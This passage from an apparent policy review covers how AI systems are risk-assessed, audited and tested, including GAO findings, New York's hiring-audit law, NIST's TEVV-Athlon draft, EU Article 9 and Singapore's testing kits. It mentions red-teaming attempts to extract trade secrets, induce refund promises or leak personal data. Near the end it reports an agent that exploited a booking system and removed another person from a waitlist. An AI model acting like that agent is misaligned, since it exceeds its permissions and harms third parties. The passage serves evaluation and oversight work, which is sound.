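| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

None of the 17 assessments fully completed the sixth activity, evaluating the level of risk, and only one gave the likelihood of any risk. The agencies could therefore list uses of AI and sensible precautions, but had no sound basis for deciding which precautions to prioritize.

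These results are partly due to the agencies' 90-day deadline and to the template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which did not include likelihood or the matching of measures to risks. A better template would probably have produced better assessments, but agencies also reported a lack of data on uses and risks. DHS improved the template in August 2024 but did not close all the gaps. According to GAO, its recommendation to close the remaining gaps was still open in February 2026, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

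*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examined NIST's framework more directly, but with simulated staff. The language model GPT-5.5 played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person in charge of the system. In each role, it had to apply the framework to problems such as a poorly justified loan refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who rely too much on the system. A language model then scored the 120 responses.

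The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own role, but more trouble getting a warning to someone with the power to act on it and getting the decision back to the people who had to carry it out. The framework also suited a conventional model for assessing loan risk better than an AI assistant built into loan officers' work, where risk depended more on how officers interpreted the assistant's output and how much they relied on it.

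Simons and Broniatowski did not aim to predict how real employees behave, and language models both wrote and scored the answers in their study. The study is therefore more useful for suggesting where to look for problems than for estimating how common they are. At the logistics firm, for instance, an auditor could ask what happened the last time a recruiter reported a suspicious pattern of rejections.

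### Attempts to calculate risk automatically

Calculating ratings by fixed rules can reduce the role of opinion. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) applies this approach to security. An assessor inspects material such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Software then uses these scores and a public catalogue of attack techniques to rate how feasible each attack is. The same scores always produce the same ratings, and the researchers proved that a stronger control never raises an attack's feasibility rating.

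When the researchers set some controls to the top score for five open-source projects, the overall risk index fell, for example from 324 to 266 in one project and from 198 to 184 in another. The rating of the worst attack did not change because other controls against it were still missing. This shows that the rules respond sensibly, but the researchers did not measure whether attacks became less likely to succeed. A person also still assigns the initial scores.

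Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continually from a system's behaviour after release. They define risk as expected harm, R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) its probability and L(ω) the size of the harm. This is a general form of the calculation for the recruitment model. They divide the risk among a system's datasets, hardware and model, and give each a limit, or budget. The monitoring software cannot look inside the system, so it works from inputs and outputs in a repeating cycle:

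1. Predict the system's next interaction.
2. Calculate how surprising the actual interaction is, as −ln p, where p is the probability the software had given it.
3. Estimate a hidden risk state for each of the three components, and convert it to a rating from 0 to 1.
4. Choose an intervention if a rating is above its threshold, such as switching off a data source.
5. Update the software's own model, then start again.

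Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant is usually cautious, but when a clinician asks about combining two medicines, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. The software had given such confident, unsourced answers a probability of 0.04, so the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5. The software estimates the dataset's risk state at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The dataset's rating, which is the probability that this state is above zero, is 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3. The hardware and the model are rated 0.011 and 0.036, below their thresholds of 0.2. The software therefore disables a data source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that these changes will lower the dataset's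 rating to about 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju assumed all these numbers for the example, and they have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. They prove many theorems, but these depend on conditions that an organisation would have to check itself. Suppose an effective intervention lowers total risk by at least 2 units on average, and otherwise risk can rise by up to 3. One theorem guarantees that expected risk will fall if interventions are effective more than 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of the time. The theorem does not provide a way to measure how often they are effective, so the logistics firm would still have to test its recruiters.

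A rating of 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not a 97.7% chance of harm. Someone would have to calibrate it against real harm before comparing it with a risk tolerance. Banerjee and Raju point out that surprise is not the same as risk. For example, a recruitment model that has rejected people with career breaks since its first day is entirely predictable. CENTRY might still give it a high rating, depending on the starting assumptions and on whether the training records linked similar behaviour to a known cause.

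Banerjee and Raju propose validating CENTRY by degrading one component at a time and checking whether its rating rises while the others stay steady. They also want to add components for human oversight and the setting in which people use a system. The current version has no separate rating for either, so it might not identify the logistics firm's original problem, a model used on the wrong group of applicants.

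## Evidence from practice: pilots, compliance studies and tester accreditation

Nobody has yet tried CENTRY on a real system, but testers and auditors have tried simpler methods on many. In Singapore, specialist firms tested 17 AI applications for the organisations responsible for them. In New York City, employers who use software to decide whom to hire have had to publish audits of it since 2023, and several groups have checked how many did.

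### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how organisations test generative AI in practice. They paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI application. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States.

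The AI Verify Foundation required each application in its pilot to use at least one large language model and be live or heading for release. The tester had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not only the model inside it. The pilot covered technical tests but not process checks. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and a person stayed involved in the work in 12.

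Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, then tested some of them in the time available. Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers, came up in 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of sector rules and harmful content came up in nine each, reputational damage and unfair bias in five each, and security and improper disclosure of data in three each. The same risk could mean different things. Harmful content included anything that might offend local religious or racial sensitivities for a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, and unsafe answers about alcohol for a health chatbot in Singapore.

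Testers got their test inputs in four ways, and many used more than one:

| Source of test inputs | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated situations, especially unusual ones | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated their questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | SoftServe used a hospital's past medical reports |
| Red-teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets |
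| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety benchmarks on the health chatbot |

Benchmarks came last because no public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about one company's internal documents.

Testers relied mostly on people and language models to judge the outputs, using each in 13 or 14 applications (the foundation's text and table differ by one). Most testers who used language models also checked the models' marks against human judgements. Even a standard metric such as "faithfulness" could be ambiguous. It can mean that the source documents support an answer or only that they do not contradict it. If a chatbot tells a traveller that a lounge has showers and the airport's documents never mention showers, the answer is faithful only in the second sense.

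Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 applications. Technical access and confidentiality were each a problem for five. In four, testers could not see the application's intermediate steps, and in another four they struggled to get enough of the experts' time. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it on deciding what to test, so most ran only a few hundred test cases. By the 3/n rule, an application with no failures in 300 cases could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

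The foundation's report also contains a mistake on this point. In a guest article, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that detecting a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. It takes about 92,000, the solution to (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.0001. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The foundation recommends that organisations choose which risks to test based on how the application will be used, set aside time to create test data, and examine the application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. It accepts language models as judges if people calibrate them carefully. It also recommends involving subject experts throughout, and warns that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

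### A hospital and a hiring tool

Changi General Hospital built one of the 17 applications. The application extracts eight key facts from reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, then recommends follow-up according to a US guideline. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a standard quality metric, but wanted to know whether that score was reliable enough.

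Such a metric may treat all facts as equally important, so a summary with seven of eight facts right would score 88% even if the wrong one was the number of polyps and the patient's next examination depended on it. SoftServe, the tester, therefore checked the facts and the recommendation separately against answers from medical experts. It also wrote the guideline as computer rules to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The test used about 100 anonymised reports and took around 30 hours of staff time.

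In some cases, the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes, though the same mistake could harm another patient. SoftServe also found that its own rules did not cover some unusual cases, so the test needed correcting as well as the application.

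The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but even good scores on 100 reports would be too little evidence to justify removing human checks. If the application made 95 correct recommendations out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 89% to 98%. The foundation also notes that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports.

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese startup, uses a language model to score candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how the tester, Fairly AI, created synthetic candidates who gave identical answers but differed in sex and race. Fairly AI then calculated impact ratios, with 0.8 as the threshold, and repeated the scoring because the results varied from run to run.

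This test isolates one possible cause of bias, the model's reaction to a candidate's sex or race. But real candidates do not give identical answers. A model might mark down phrasing that is common among people who learned the language as adults, and the synthetic candidates would not reveal this. Fairly AI's test of quality was also easy to pass, since good answers only had to score above the average of all answers and bad ones below it. A model that gave every good answer 51 and every bad answer 49 would pass, but its scores would be of little use to a hiring manager.

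The organisations in the pilot volunteered by answering the foundation's call for expressions of interest, and those with serious doubts about their applications had less reason to do so. IMDA and the foundation also chose not to ask for the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence about how testers work and what obstacles they face, but it provides no estimate of how often such applications fail.

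### New York City's audit law

Fairly AI based its synthetic candidates on the audit requirements of New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since 5 July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

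The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The auditor then converts these rates to impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also does not require the employer to work out who could be harmed, set a risk tolerance or fix anything. It therefore covers part of NIST's Measure function, but not Map or Manage.

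The median can also differ from the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply, and 520 from Group A and 480 from Group B score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 120 from Group A and 80 from Group B, the ratio for its actual decisions is 0.67, but the audit would not include that figure.

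Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two firms could buy the same recruitment model, and only one would need an audit because it gives the model's score more weight than any other factor. A job applicant has no way of knowing how much weight an employer gives the score.

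### What the compliance studies found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law by not posting an audit. Some might not use such a tool, some might have decided that theirs fell outside the law, and others might still be looking for an auditor or have posted the audit somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and it prevents outsiders from counting the employers that break the law.

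The published results looked good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier study found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The city's fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and publish them. If only 2 of the other 40 publish, 97% of the published audits will be good, compared with 60% of all audits.

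Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 96%, because the 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a few low ratios can be spread over many audits. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups.

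The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of them generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores will find roughly equal rates for every group, whatever the hiring tool does.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If the logistics firm had been in New York, it could have posted an audit based entirely on office applicants. A reader might not have noticed, since Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, but auditors disagreed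 about which groups to include.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could affect a group's selection rate. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them were selected, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(a + x) to (s + x)/(a + x).

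A bias audit published by the hiring software company Eightfold shows how wide this range can be. Its *Responsible AI* page gives scoring rates of 75.4% for 1,250 men and 74.7% for 395 women, an impact ratio of 0.99. Another 1,235 people, or 43% of the total, did not give their gender. If they were all women, the impact ratio would be 0.24 if none of them had reached the required score (a women's rate of 295/1,630, or 18%) and 1.24 if all of them had.

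Both extremes are very unlikely. Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 on the same extreme assumption. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else. That estimate is probably fairer, but it still leaves many audits inconclusive. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

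Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas, describe similar difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They list data requirements, the range of groups covered and data reliability among the problems that other cities should address before copying the law.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

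In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. One company can account for several instances, so the 17 instances do not necessarily involve 17 companies. But the gap suggests that even the responsible agency often missed problems it was looking for.

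The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. If the department follows through, more employers may comply than in the 2024 study. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

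### Outside assessment of both process and results

An auditor working under Local Law 144 can report accurate impact ratios without asking who approved the tool or what the employer will do about a low ratio. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a broader assessment of both an organisation's process and the system's results. They call it "assurance" to distinguish it from an audit, which they regard as narrower, more punitive and usually done after release.

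An assessor first uses a table of responsibilities to establish what each person should do at each stage of the system's life. The assessor then interviews leaders, developers, users and people the system affects, with a set of questions for each group, and uses a rubric of good practice to help judge their answers, the data, the models and the test results. The final report includes recommended improvements. At the logistics firm, an assessor would probably have discovered the mismatch by asking the developers which applicants they had tested and the recruiters which applicants they received.

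Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that tags documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They conclude that the process is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to a system, but they describe this evidence as early.

The researchers ran both trials themselves, so the trials don't show whether an assessor who knows the method less well would find the same problems. The experts judged how useful the process seemed without using it, which is weaker evidence than results from actual use. Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better process leads to better results, and say that this would take long studies in several fields. A smaller step would be to give the same system to two teams, one using this process and one doing an ordinary audit, and compare the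 faults they find.

### How auditors turn a measurement into a grade

Even when assessors agree on a measurement, they may disagree about how serious the result is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains how Eticas judges seriousness, drawing on more than ten years of evaluations and audits. The firm divides AI risks into ten categories. Because two of these are governance and organisational readiness, its auditors look for problems in the client's organisation as well as in its models.

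The worked example tests whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, leaks personal data. A tester gives the model someone's email address and then tries to make it reveal the address to another person. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, in 51% with one example and in 84% with three. Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

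The average leak rate of 45% would have hidden that the model's protection collapsed after a single example. The thresholds also depend on the type of leak. The highest severity starts at a leak rate of 60% for data that a user has just typed in, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because users don't know that the model holds it.

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, so another firm could run identical tests, set different thresholds and award a C. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call them a first attempt. The leak rates come from a public benchmark, not from an audit of a client's system. Eticas keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, which protects its business but makes its grades harder for outsiders to check.

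### Accrediting the testers

Organisations that hire an AI tester have had little basis for judging whether it is qualified. When Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms on 18 May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Participants in the 2025 pilot had suggested such a scheme.

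On 14 October 2026, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The programme assesses firms' testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific testing skills. IMDA's chief executive said it does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). A hospital should therefore check that a firm's accreditation covers the risks it wants tested.

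The foundation compares the services a firm claims to offer with published guidance, such as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which has methods for testing five risks. Firms pay no fee, which removes one conflict of interest that certifiers face. But firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, which is unrelated to how well they test.

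According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and an accredited firm's assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test. It does not cover later updates or problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. The organisation that hires the tester remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

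All five names also appear among the testers in the 2025 pilot, although PwC may have used a different unit there. Experienced firms were likely to qualify first, so the overlap is not suspicious, but it means the programme has so far recognised firms the foundation already knew. The United Kingdom has a shortage of standards for accrediting AI assurance firms, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountancy body ICAEW.

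Pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The foundation could measure how closely testers agree by planting known faults in an application and giving it to all five firms. If one firm found nine of ten faults and another found four, customers would learn of a difference in performance that the firms' shared accreditation mark does not show.

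## Designs that combine testing with risk management

An accredited tester examines only the risks it has agreed on with its client. Choosing those risks before the test and deciding what to do about the result afterwards are risk management tasks. NIST, the European Union, ISO and Singapore's IMDA have each written a procedure that joins testing to risk management.

### The common pattern

The procedures differ a good deal in detail and legal force, and NIST's concentrates on the first two steps, but the cycle is roughly this:

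1. The organisation assesses the risks of a particular use, then decides what to test and what result would be good enough.
2. It runs the tests and uses the results to revise its estimate of each risk.
3. It compares the new estimate with its risk tolerance, and releases the system, adds controls or stops.
4. It monitors the system after release, and tests again if the system, its use or its failure rate changes.

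A fictional bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts. (All the bank's figures in this section are invented.) It expects 100,000 conversations a year and will tolerate 50 seriously wrong answers reaching customers in that time, meaning answers that could cost a customer £100 or more. So before testing, the bank knows to look for costly mistakes and to require a rate of at most 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%. If it had started with the tests, it might have run a general-knowledge benchmark and had no way of telling whether the chatbot's score of 92% was good enough.

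*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, uses a system's risk classification to determine how much testing it needs. A team first classifies the system by its effect on legal rights and safety, the scale of its use and the novelty of the technology. A tool that corrects typing errors gets light checks, while one that diagnoses patients gets exhaustive tests and possibly an external audit. The team sets its performance targets in writing during planning, and senior officials later use the evidence to decide whether to go ahead. The team tests again when there is new data or a new version of the model.

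The four designs have different standing:

| Design | Legal force | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | None; a draft for comment | An illustrative example in the draft |
| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None as a legal duty |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulator calls for it | Based on existing standards for testing software |
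| Singapore's starter kit for agents | Voluntary guidance | Case studies of real systems |

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST published the draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a way to build a customised assessment of any kind of AI system, from a statistical model to an agent. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the names of its four stages:

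1. **Articulate and organize.** The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and how.
3. **Apply and measure.** It carries out the measurements.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It interprets the results so that they can support a decision.

The finished assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. Its Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In one Event at the bank, testers might hold typical customer conversations with the chatbot. In another, red-teamers might try to talk it into promising a refund. A program that marks the transcripts could serve as a Tool. One Block might cover whether the chatbot quotes fees correctly, and another whether it passes difficult cases to staff.

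NIST's draft illustrates the method with a constructed example of a TEVV-Athlon, which can show how the parts fit together. Finding out whether organisations make better decisions when they use the method would require a trial.

NIST has tried a similar mixture of tests before. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and three levels of testing (model testing, red-teaming and field testing). The researchers annotated the dialogues and gave the testers questionnaires.

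The bank could learn something different from each level. Prepared questions would give it an error rate, and red-teamers would find out what a determined customer can extract. A field test might show that customers leave out a detail the right answer depends on, such as whether an account is joint. Seven applications are too few to show how well the combination works in general, but they show that an evaluator can run all three levels on the same application.

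#### Tests chosen to flatter

Marks, a governance and risk consultant, points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the bank reuses the same 600 test questions for every version of its chatbot, and developers correct each wrong answer they find, the chatbot will eventually answer all 600 correctly, but the bank will have learned little about the other questions customers ask. The bank could draw new questions for each release and keep them from the developers.

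That would not help if the bank repeated the test until the chatbot passed. Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 0.05%, the most the bank can tolerate. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 conversations without a serious error. If the team tests ten versions, all with this same error rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A report on that version alone would look convincing, so the bank should record every test it runs, including the failures.

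NIST's draft recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. But the organisation still chooses the objectives, and it could choose easy ones. The bank might set out to show that its chatbot is polite, carry out all four stages conscientiously and never check what the chatbot tells customers about fees. Marks suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. Asking the bank the last question would reveal that it had not checked the chatbot's answers about fees.

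Marks considers the draft's flexibility part of its value. NIST probably could not have written a fixed list of tests for every use of AI, and it says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". With this flexibility, however, two banks can each complete a TEVV-Athlon and get results that nobody can compare. The draft also leaves the decision about release to the organisation, so the bank would still need a risk tolerance and someone with the authority to apply it.

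### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to combine testing with risk management. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, they must run a risk management system as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the AI system's life. The provider is the company that develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

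The process has four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse. It evaluates any further risks that monitoring reveals after the system goes on the market. Finally, it adopts measures to deal with all these risks. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be acceptable.

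The provider tests the system to find the most suitable risk management measures, and to make sure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements. The provider can test at any point in development but must do so before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires "prior defined" thresholds, so a provider must set its limits before testing. This prohibits a common abuse, in which a provider measures a false negative rate of, say, 9% and then claims that its limit was always 10%. An investigator could check this from the technical documentation, which must include the metrics and dated, signed test reports.

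The word "probabilistic" also matters, because few AI systems can meet a requirement never to fail. A provider might instead commit to a false negative rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. The Act does not set that threshold, and neither do AI Verify and NIST's framework. But a provider under the Act has to defend its choice to an authority, while a company using a voluntary framework may never have to explain its threshold to anyone.

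The recruitment model from earlier sections would fall under Article 9 because the Act classes software for filtering job applications as high-risk. The software company would be the provider. If it knowingly sold the model to a logistics firm, it could hardly argue that use on warehouse applicants was unforeseeable, so it would have had to consider the risk before the sale.

Even there, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider can warn customers against rejecting people automatically, but it has little control over how a firm's recruiters use the scores. The Act puts separate duties on the organisations that deploy high-risk systems.

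A chatbot that answers questions about bank fees would probably not count as high-risk, while one that assesses people's creditworthiness would. The fictional bank could still follow Article 9 voluntarily.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Authorities have therefore not yet made any enforcement decisions that show what they will accept as a suitable threshold or an acceptable residual risk.

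### Choosing test techniques by risk

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, gives requirements and guidance for applying the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). It is for testers who already know which risks matter. They use the risks of a system, and of its development and maintenance, to choose test practices, approaches and techniques for the whole system or its components.

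The bank might match risks with techniques like this:

| Risk | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on how a customer words the question | Ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers |
| An update spoils an answer that used to be right | Put the same questions to the old and new versions |
| The chatbot searches an out-of-date price list | Test the search component separately |
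| A customer talks the chatbot into promising a refund | Red-teaming |

The technique in the first row, a form of metamorphic testing, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the chatbot gives two different fees for the same transfer, at least one is wrong. The test therefore takes little effort to prepare, which is useful when experts have little time to write model answers. But a chatbot that consistently quotes the wrong fee would pass, so the bank would also need some questions with known answers.

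Choosing techniques by risk keeps a team from running only the tests it already has software for, but it doesn't help with risks the team has missed. If nobody at the bank thought of out-of-date prices, nobody would test the search component on its own, and the other tests would catch the problem only if they happened to include a question about a price that had changed.

A technical specification is voluntary, although a customer could write it into a contract. More detailed standards may follow. In April, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If ISO adopts it, customers should find it easier to compare different testers' work. The thresholds would probably still differ, because they depend on how the system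 is used.

### Singapore's starter kits

In January 2026, IMDA published a starter kit for applications built on language models, and in October it extended the approach to agents. The January kit is a set of voluntary guidelines with a lot of advice on the link between risk and testing. IMDA connects the kit to AI Verify's outcomes 4.1 and 7.2, on testing for safety and bias, and to the first two categories of NIST's Measure function.

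An organisation starts by judging the severity and likelihood of each risk. An application is more likely to cause severe harm if it is used in a field such as health, affects vulnerable people, is open to the public or connects to other systems. Failures are more likely if nobody reviews the outputs or there are too many to review properly. Fine-tuning can also make failures more likely, because this further training may weaken the original model's safeguards. When the stakes are higher, the organisation tests a wider range of situations and repeats each test more often.

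#### Setting and changing the threshold

IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, partly to prevent them from "moving goalposts" after seeing the results. It suggests hard gates and comparative thresholds. A hard gate is a non-negotiable limit for severe or irreversible harm, such as zero failures on a benchmark for illegal content. A comparative threshold is set relative to something else, such as human performance, a similar application or the previous version. Developers of the most advanced models have another kind of threshold, for dangerous capabilities.

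Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall pass mark with a stricter rule for some subjects. It has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so an application could give up to 80 unsafe responses and still meet the threshold. But a single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation whatever the overall score.

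A comparative threshold is only as strict as its baseline. If the bank's call-centre staff give seriously wrong answers in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, a chatbot that does so in 50 would be an improvement. If the previous chatbot did so in 2,000, a new one that does so in 1,900 would also be an improvement, but would still be unacceptable.

IMDA also allows organisations to tighten a threshold after testing or, with proper justification, to lower it. This could let an organisation relax a threshold simply because its system failed to meet it. A reasonable way to judge a change is to check whether the tolerance for harm has changed. Suppose the bank first requires the chatbot's own error rate to be below 0.05%, then has a person check each answer before the customer sees it and relaxes the requirement to 0.5%. That is legitimate if the checks catch nine errors in ten, because the limit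 is still 50 errors reaching customers. If the bank instead raised that limit to 500 because the test had gone badly, it would expose customers to ten times the harm with no new safeguard.

#### Testing with few resources

Small firms may find all this too expensive. IMDA suggests that they run a suitable subset of a benchmark, repeat only a targeted part of it, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers, and consider more thorough tests if the results are poor. This approach is sensible for finding problems, but a small test can't rule out rare ones. A firm that sees no failures in 60 representative trials can conclude only that the system's failure rate is probably below 5%. Repeating the borderline prompts would not lower that limit, because those prompts are not a representative sample.

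Identifying the risks takes less work. CREX, a startup, sells hotels a platform for reporting their carbon emissions. It listed how customers would use the platform and asked which risks mattered in each case. The main one was inaccurate emissions figures. CREX also worried that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions, or that the system might leak customers' data. It used this list to plan its tests and safeguards. Most small firms will not have the guidance CREX had from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, but they could make a list like this in a day or two.

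#### What changes with agents

The October kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor and retest. Testers examine what an agent did throughout a task as well as the outcome. Chee reports that they check which tools it used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it respected its permissions. They also check that the safeguards work.

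One incident that IMDA's chief executive mentioned at the launch shows why this is necessary. In Australia, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the customer had a place in the class might have counted this as a success, but someone who read the log would have found the intrusion.

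Suppose the bank upgrades its chatbot to an agent that can issue refunds. Testers could plant a customer record that the agent has no permission to open, give the agent a task that the record would help with, and search the log for attempts to open it. They should count failures per task instead of per action, because small risks add up over a task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the agent's permissions and a task takes 20 independent actions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, which would affect about 2,000 of every 100,000 tasks.

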